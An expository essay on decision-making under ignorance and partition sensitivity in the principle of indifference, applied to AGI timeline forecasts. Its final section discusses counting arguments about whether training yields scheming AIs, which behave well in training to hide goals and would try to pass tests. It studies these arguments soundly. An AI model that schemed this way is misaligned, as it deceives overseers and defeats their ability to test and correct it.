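Gustafsson concludes that if sensitivity to the list of states disqualifies the Laplace rule, it disqualifies every plausible rule, so it cannot be a reason to prefer one of the rivals. He claims to have shown that the problem is more widespread than Binmore thought, not to have solved it.

The Laplace rule also has an axiom in its favour to weigh against column duplication. Under this axiom, a bonus that the chooser receives in one state, whatever she does, should not affect her choice. Maskin reports that Milnor proved the Laplace rule is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with symmetry, a weak form of dominance and consistency when options are added. Gustafsson's example, where one option is worth 8 and 2 and the other is worth 1 and 7, illustrates the reasoning. Subtracting 1 from both options in the first state and 2 from both in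 the second leaves 7 and 0 against 0 and 5. By symmetry, 7 and 0 is as good as 0 and 7, which is better than 0 and 5, so the first option is better.

Maximin violates this bonus axiom. A promise to pay the photographer $7,000 if the actress appears in Paris, wherever he is, makes his worst outcome $7,000 if he stays and $6,000 if he flies. Maximin then requires him to stay, although the gift does not depend on his choice. This is a serious point in favor of the Laplace rule. But neither Milnor's theorem nor Sinn's proof determines which list to use, and applying the Laplace rule to the longer list favors the other option.

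A defender of maximin can resist Gustafsson's conclusion by rejecting strong dominance. Someone who cares only about what she is guaranteed to get gives no weight to the extra unit that o₃ offers in S₂′. This position is consistent, but it is hard to see why anyone would turn down an improvement with no downside. If she uses dominance to break ties, she prefers o₃ to o₁ while ranking each of them equal to o₂, so her preferences violate transitivity instead.

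Schwarz points out that philosophers have already contested strong dominance by appeal to risk aversion, and independence of added options by appeal to politeness. (A polite guest may decline the largest slice of cake but take the same slice once a larger one is on the table.) He replies that the theorem applies equally to someone who cares only about immediate pleasure, and that such a person has neither excuse. He thinks that all rules for choosing without probabilities, including the Laplace rule, are terrible, and that this helps to explain why any minimally rational person has probabilities. Someone who takes this view can still endorse the objection while accepting that it applies to every rule.

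The phrase "proves too much" also obscures differences in how much rules depend on the list of states. Leximin satisfies the other four conditions, and splitting states can change its ranking of two options only when their worst outcomes are equal. In Situation Three, for example, duplicating S₂ makes o₂ the winner, while duplicating S₁ makes o₁ the winner. In the photographer's case the worst outcomes differ, so splitting states cannot change the ranking. Under the Laplace rule, splitting states can reverse the ranking whenever each of two options is better in some state. The theorem shows that a rule satisfying the other conditions must be sensitive to the list in some cases, but not that it must be sensitive in almost all cases. A critic can therefore object instead to how much the Laplace rule depends on the list. Leximin is not an attractive alternative, though, since it also requires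 you to refuse the deal about the plastic bag.

Another blog post, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), describes a family of rules between these two. The chooser arranges each option's outcomes from worst to best and assigns a weight to each position. If every weight is positive, the rule satisfies strong dominance, and if all the weights are equal, it is the Laplace rule. But there is one position for each state, so splitting a state adds a position and the chooser needs a new set of weights. The rule is therefore not invariant under splitting.

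### Individuating states by possible outcomes

If some sensitivity is unavoidable, a defender of the Laplace rule needs a non-arbitrary way to list the states. Gustafsson tentatively suggests treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He says "possible" rather than "available" because, if only the available options mattered, adding an option could divide a state, change the probabilities and reverse the ranking of the existing options.

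Los Angeles and New York therefore count as two states, even though the photographer's options do not distinguish them, because he could have had a bet on Los Angeles. But he could also have had a bet on a particular district of Paris, or on a street in that district. Gustafsson himself notes that for almost any split of a state, there is probably some possible act with different outcomes in the two parts, so the number of states would grow enormously.

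Counting outcomes instead of states does not help either. In Situation Five, o₁ and o₃ can each lead to an outcome worth 1 or an outcome worth 2. If each outcome gets probability 1/2, the two options have the same expected value, which again violates strong dominance.

Schwarz argues that distinguishing states so finely can also lead to terrible advice. Suppose you have seen 1,000 ravens, all of them black. You can choose between a bet that pays £1 if the next raven is black and one that pays £1 if it is not. There are more ways for a raven to be some other color than to be black, and possible bets distinguish all of them. If each way gets equal probability, you should bet that the next raven will not be black.

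A uniform distribution over states described as finely as complete sequences of raven colors makes it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose there are ten colors and every sequence of colors for 1,001 ravens is equally probable. Ten of these sequences begin with 1,000 black ravens, and only one of the ten has a black raven next. After you have seen 1,000 black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is therefore 1/10, the same as before you had seen any.

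Gustafsson could reply that someone who has seen 1,000 ravens is not ignorant and should use the probabilities she has. The Laplace rule would then not apply to her. But if she was once ignorant and used the rule then, she started from a distribution on which she could learn nothing from the ravens. Schwarz also doubts that the proposal is coherent, since the number of states is probably infinite. He sees more promise in White's idea of giving equal probability to states between which the evidence is neutral. But he does not regard this as a rule for deciding under ignorance, because a person who follows it first adopts degrees of belief and then acts on them.

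### Ignorance without a single distribution

All these repairs of the Laplace rule assume that an ignorant person should end up with a probability for each state. Norton (2008) rejects this assumption in *Ignorance and Indifference*. He considers the principle of indifference nearly a platitude, as long as it requires only equal belief. He thinks the paradoxes arise because we also require equal beliefs to be equal probabilities. He argues that in complete ignorance we should have the same degree of belief in every contingent claim (one that could be true or false) and in each of its contingent parts.

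For the photographer, this means believing "Los Angeles", "New York" and "Los Angeles or New York" to the same degree, I. If these degrees were probabilities, the third would be the sum of the first two, so I would equal 2I and would have to be 0. "Paris" is believed to the same degree, so the three cities together would have probability 0 instead of 1. Norton's state of ignorance is therefore not a probability distribution.

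Norton has a second argument, which does not rely on splitting. In it, you are waiting for a coded message about two matters, land and sea. There are two code books, and each message means in one book the negation of what it means in the other. You think code 6 means "sea", then learn that the other book is in use, so it means "not sea". If you are completely ignorant, this correction does not change how strongly you believe the message. You must therefore believe "sea" and "not sea" equally, and the same holds for "land and sea" and its negation. He adds only that a claim can never deserve less belief than something that implies it, and derives a single degree of belief for all the contingent claims. Probabilities cannot behave this way, because every such claim would need a probability of 1/2, including each of three mutually exclusive claims about different cities.

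This explains well why indifference leads to contradictions, but it gives the photographer no way to choose, because he cannot calculate an expected utility from degrees of belief that are not additive. Norton acknowledges that the state of ignorance he describes is not additive and cannot be updated on evidence in the ordinary way, and he is interested in its use in inductive logic, not in decisions.

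A more common proposal is to represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions. The photographer might use a set in which one distribution gives Paris a probability of 1/3 and another gives it 1/2. The threshold of 4/9 lies between these values, so staying is better on one distribution and flying on the other, and neither option is ruled out. He no longer has to treat one of the tables as correct. Norton objects that such a set only imitates ignorance, since every distribution in it obeys the additive law that ignorance violates. Binmore doubts that someone who cannot make her hunches consistent will end up with anything as tidy as a set of distributions.

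Sets of probability distributions also offer a way to avoid Gustafsson's theorem. Suppose that one option counts as at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high on every distribution that gives each state a positive probability. This ranking satisfies four of the conditions, including invariance under splitting, but it violates state symmetry because it leaves o₁ and o₂ unranked in Situation Three. Gustafsson thinks that this gap has no rational basis, since every advantage of one option is matched by an equal advantage of the other. The ranking also compares two options only if one is at least as good as the other in every state, so it gives no guidance in the photographer's case.

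Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that there is no satisfactory rule for choosing with unsharp probabilities, which are ranges or sets instead of single numbers. His argument uses two bets on a claim H, offered one immediately after the other. The chooser knows about both in advance, cares only about money and will not change her mind about H between the bets.

| | H is true | H is false |
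|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so it would be irrational to reject both. Anyone with a single probability for H accepts at least one, because A is favorable below 60% and B is favorable above 40%. But suppose someone's probability for H is the whole range from 10% to 80%. On a permissive rule, an option is acceptable if some probability in the range supports it. That person may then reject A and later reject B, giving up a certain $5.

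A strict rule would avoid this, for instance by having her bet as if her probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range. Elga objects that evidence too vague to support an exact probability can hardly support exact betting odds. For the photographer, the midpoint between 1/3 and 1/2 is 5/12, which is Sinn's average again. Elga also rejects rules that tie later choices to earlier ones. If rejecting A narrowed her range to 60–80%, she would accept B, but by the same principle, putting on a raincoat could make a person confident that it will rain. A plan to accept B after rejecting A also cannot bind someone who cares only about money, since B has the same payoffs whether or not anyone offered her A first.

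In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend one of the rules Elga criticizes, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. If the chooser thinks ahead, the bets are less damaging to this rule than they first appear. She would refuse either bet by itself, because A has an expected value as low as −$5 and B as low as −$7.50. But once she holds A, she will accept B, because adding it turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. When she considers A, she can foresee that accepting it will lead to a certain $5 and refusing it will lead to nothing. She therefore accepts both bets, without changing her beliefs or binding herself to a plan.

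The rule also gives the photographer an answer. With 1/3 and 1/2 in his set, staying is worth at least $5,000 and flying at least $5,500, so he flies. But he obtained those probabilities from two lists of states. If he had used the three-city list and a list with three American cities, the set would have contained 1/3 and 1/4, and he would have stayed. To avoid favoring any list, he could include the probabilities from all of them. The probability of Paris would then take every fractional value between 0 and 1, and the lowest expected utility of each option would come arbitrarily close to its worst outcome. He would in effect be using maximin. His choice would no longer depend on the list, but he would also have to refuse the million pounds to avoid the risk of losing a penny.

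## Uniform priors in forecasts about AI

Forecasters often start from a uniform prior when they estimate the probability of something that has never happened, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Some forecasters treat each year of AI research as a trial that could have produced AGI but did not. They then need a rule for turning a run of failures into a probability of success.

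### The rule of succession

The usual choice is Laplace's rule of succession. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, call it the oldest Bayesian account, after Bayes's own, of how to generalize from observed cases. Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance p of success, and give p a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Each failure multiplies the weight on a value of p by 1 − p, so after n failures the weight is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over p, the probability of no success in the next m trials is

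(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Before any trials, n is 0, so the first trial has a probability of success of 1/2, whatever a trial is. AI research began as a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If trials start in 1957, the rule gives these probabilities of AGI:

| Length of a trial | In the first year | In the first ten years | By 2036, after failures up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 50% | 91% | 19.8% |
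| One month | 92% | 99.2% | 20.0% |
| One day | 99.7% | 99.97% | 20.0% |

The forecast for the early years depends heavily on how the forecaster divides up time. A uniform prior on the chance of success per day is not uniform on the chance per year, just as a uniform prior on volume is not uniform on density.

By 2020 the forecast hardly depends on the length of a trial. With k trials a year, the probability of no AGI from 2021 to 2036 is (64k + 1)/(80k + 1), which is close to 64/80 for every k. In a comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (2021), Davidson's forum post announcing the study, Nuño Sempere concluded that the unit stops mattering once a bit of time has passed. He ruled out AGI until 2028 and got a probability of about 10% for the remaining years to 2036, whether he used yearly or daily trials.

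Davidson agreed, but replied that the two units give similar forecasts only once so much time has passed that, with either unit, the rule gives a high probability to AGI having already arrived. With yearly trials, the rule gave a probability of 64/65, or more than 98%, to AGI arriving by 2020, and it did not arrive.

The forecasts from yearly and daily trials also stop agreeing if the forecaster has any doubt about the rule. In an example adapted from Davidson's reply, she starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and applies Laplace's rule to the other 80%. Sixty-four years of failure are then strong evidence of impossibility, because the rule made them so unlikely. Her probability of AGI by 2036 falls to about 1% with yearly trials and about 0.003% with daily trials. So the objection still applies in 2020 to anyone who seriously considers that the rule may be a poor guide.

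### Removing the unit of time

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) tried to repair the rule. In their example, two seismologists have seen no earthquake for a decade and estimate the chance of another quiet decade. The one who treats a decade as a single trial gets 2/3, and the one who counts ten yearly trials gets 11/21, or about 52%.

Their repair replaces separate trials with a continuous rate of events. They look for a prior on the rate that stays the same when the unit of time changes, which leads to a log-uniform prior, as it did for Jaynes. If S events have occurred in a period T, the chance of none in a further period t is then

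(1 + t/T)^(−S).

This works for earthquakes that have happened, but for AGI S is 0, so the formula gives AGI no chance of ever arriving. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one "virtual" success, an imaginary observation that keeps the probability of arrival above zero. The chance of no event becomes 1/(1 + t/T). For the seismologists this is exactly 1/2. For AGI, T is 64 years and t is 16, so the probability of arrival by 2036 is 20%.

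The 20% no longer depends on the unit of time, but it does depend on assuming one virtual success. Laplace's uniform prior also amounts to one virtual success, together with one virtual failure. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, uses half of each and gives about 11%. A prior that is uniform on the logarithm of the odds uses none and gives 0%. A contributor to *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an online discussion, notes that starting from the probability instead of the odds or log-odds is a somewhat arbitrary choice. The difference between these priors remains however many failures accumulate. With v virtual successes, the chance of no AGI over the next 16 years is roughly (64/80)^v, or 0.8^v, and it will be about the same for any later period a quarter as long as the record at that time.

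The repaired rule also implies that an event that has not happened yet has an even chance of taking at least as long again as the time already passed. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. If we use only that fact, we should expect it to stand for about another month, although we know that most buildings last much longer. Sevilla and Erdil accept this limitation and advise forecasters to use such knowledge when they have it.

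### Which quantity to count

A forecaster could count something other than time. AGI might depend more on how much computing power people have used, and that amount does not grow at a constant rate.

Suppose that total computing power has grown tenfold nine times since research began, from one unit to a billion, without producing AGI, and will grow tenfold once more. A forecaster who counts each unit as a trial has seen a billion failures and expects nine billion more trials, so her probability of success is 90%. Another forecaster counts each tenfold increase as a trial, so that going from 1 unit to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100. He has seen nine failures and expects one more trial, which gives him a probability of about 10%.

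Smaller trials do not help, because each forecaster can divide their own trials as finely as they like and get the same answer as before. Further evidence moves their forecasts apart, even though both apply the same rule to the same history. If the next tenfold increase also fails, the first forecaster again gives the one after it a 90% chance, while the second lowers the chance to about 9%.

Davidson found a similar spread with real quantities. When he varied only the definition of a trial in Laplace's rule, the probability of AGI by 2036 ranged from 14% to 71%. The highest figure came from counting each year of work by one researcher as a trial. The probability also changes with the starting date, from 7% if the trials begin in 1800 to 43% if they begin in 2000.

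Davidson thinks some of these definitions are better than others. If each researcher-year has the same chance of success and the number of researchers grows exponentially, almost all the probability of AGI falls within a period of about 20 years. Even after a thousand years of growing effort without success, the forecaster would be as confident about the next year as ever. Davidson thinks that someone deeply uncertain about the difficulty of AGI should not hold such beliefs, so he counts percentage increases instead. He adds that research seems to have diminishing returns, and that a popular economic model of technological progress fits percentage increases better.

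This is a reasonable answer to the 90% in the illustration, but it draws on knowledge about research, which someone using the Laplace rule is not supposed to have.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson objects to the plain rule mainly because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a forecaster in 1956 could have known that. Sempere pointed out that the Dartmouth organizers hoped for a significant advance from ten people in one summer. Davidson answered that they would have been wrong to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. Even in his list of unusually fast and dramatic technical progress, milestones took more than 50 years on average.

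His framework has four inputs:

- **First-trial probability:** the chance that the first trial succeeds.
- **Virtual successes:** a number that determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. The fewer there are, the faster it falls.
- **Start time:** the date from which failures count.
- **Trial definition:** what counts as one trial, such as a year or a 1% increase in computing.

For yearly trials, Davidson's central choice is a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a start in 1956. After n failures, the probability of no AGI in the next m years is then

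(299 + n) / (299 + n + m).

With n = 64 and m = 16, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. If the forecaster switches from years to months and keeps the same belief about how long AGI takes, 299 becomes 3,588, every other term also grows twelvefold, and the probability stays the same. The unit cancels because she started from a duration, giving AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years of effort, and this claim means the same thing in months. Laplace's 1/2 has no unit, so it becomes a different claim whenever someone redefines a trial.

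The start time also matters less. Moving it to 2000 raises the plain rule's forecast from 20% to 43%, but this one only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

The difficulty now is justifying the 1/300. Davidson compares AGI with groups of earlier achievements, such as technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build and technologies that transformed work and society. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the study, notes that the choice of these groups greatly affects the conclusions. Sempere also worried about counting the same evidence twice, since people think AGI is hard partly because nobody has built it. Davidson conceded that knowing this might have influenced his range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability.

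The choice of what to count still affects the result, although much less than before. These are Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036:

| One trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the most computing used to develop one system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

To combine the three definitions, Davidson gives each an initial weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights for the failures so far. His central estimate is 8%, within a range from 1% to 18%. The equal weights, which Davidson says he set by intuition, resemble Sinn's average over lists. But Davidson has reasons for leaving other definitions out, and Sinn had no such reasons when he averaged over lists of draws from an urn.

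One of Davidson's models uses a log-uniform prior directly for the amount of computation needed to develop AGI. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly over 20 tenfold increases, from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ operations, and reserves 20% for larger amounts. The lower limit is roughly the number of operations a human brain performs in two weeks, and the upper limit is an estimate of the number performed by all nervous systems in the history of evolution. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 is 15% or 29%, depending on how fast spending grows. A prior uniform in operations would put 99% of that 80% into the last two tenfold increases and make the probability of AGI by 2036 less than one in a billion. The log-uniform prior is surely the better of the two for someone who does not know the order of magnitude, but it still needs both limits, which come from biology.

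Davidson's framework deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. AI systems improved enormously from 2021 to 2025, but the framework treats those years only as further failures to develop AGI. Davidson presented his estimates as a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence about AI capabilities and progress, and far more of that evidence is available in 2026.

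More recent forecasts tend to begin with that evidence. The timelines forecast published with the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), for instance, extrapolates the growing length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. The dates it gives still depend on what the forecasters chose to measure and which curve they fitted. But new measurements can show that a curve was wrong, whereas the photographer could not learn anything about the actress by studying his tables more closely.

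The list of possible answers can also influence forecasters who never apply a formal rule. In experiments published in 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's probability estimates lean towards giving each listed answer an equal share. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis showed it too. A survey that offers "before 2040" and "2040 or later" may pull estimates for the earlier period towards 1/2, or towards 1/5 if it divides the later period into four.

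### Counting the goals of trained models

Similar reasoning appears in a debate about what AI systems will want. A scheming AI, or schemer, behaves well in training to hide goals that it means to pursue later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith sets out a "counting argument" for expecting AIs to scheme. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because many different goals would give it a reason to behave well in training. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible high-scoring models, so training should be expected to produce one.

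Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more persuasive than this strict one, which he does not endorse. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this reasoning is not especially principled.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that both versions rely on the principle of indifference. They construct a parallel argument about overfitting, where a neural network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers elsewhere, so counting functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems,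 but it learned to generalize.

Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the bad functions, even though ordinary training avoids them. They cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and no better than chance on others. These bad networks lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

The good results of trained networks on new examples are strong evidence that the number of possible functions is a poor guide to what training produces, but much weaker evidence that training avoids schemers. An overfitted network fails when researchers test it on new examples, while a schemer would try to pass such tests, so the good results are compatible with scheming. It is also fair to say that someone who knew nothing about deep learning would have been right to take overfitting seriously, and the hazy version's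 claim is only that scheming should be taken seriously too.

The partition-sensitivity objection applies to the strict version. If we count two kinds of model, "schemer" and "not a schemer" each get probability 1/2. If we count goals, schemers get nearly all the probability, but we can also divide the goals of well-behaved models as finely as we like, for example by the exact balance they strike between honesty and tact. A defender needs a reason to count goals in one particular way. Belrose and Pope consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply indifference only to the facts that explain the others. This could favor counting goals if a model's goals explain its behavior. They reply that describing an AI's goals is a way of summarizing its behavior, so the behavior is more basic. Belrose later explained that this part of their case matters only to readers who still accept some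 form of indifference.

The question of what to count goes away if we know how likely training is to reach each goal. Suppose there are N₁ scheming goals, each of which training reaches with probability w₁, and N₂ other goals, each with probability w₂. The odds of getting a schemer are

N₁w₁ : N₂w₂.

Splitting every scheming goal in two doubles their number, N₁, but halves the weight of each, w₁, so the odds of a schemer do not change. If there are a million scheming goals for every other goal, and training is equally likely to reach each goal, the odds of a schemer are a million to one. If training is instead a hundred million times more likely to reach any given non-scheming goal than any given scheming one, the odds are 1 to 100. The count therefore matters only in combination with the weights, which depend on how training selects models.

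*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post that compares counting goals to Bertrand's chords, recommends reasoning about this selection process directly. A commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny part of almost any reasonable space of possibilities, including the space of all settings of a very large network's parameters. Those settings can be counted, since a computer stores each parameter with finite precision, but training does not pick among them at random. The post's author answered that perhaps very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

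The analogy shows that a small share of the possibilities need not have a small probability, but it does not show that training favors friendly goals the way evolution favored legs. The commenter and the author agreed that counting possibilities can provide some evidence, though the author gives it less weight the less it reflects how developers train AI systems. Carlsmith, who welcomed Belrose and Pope's challenge, likewise sees empirical work as the most promising source of evidence about scheming.
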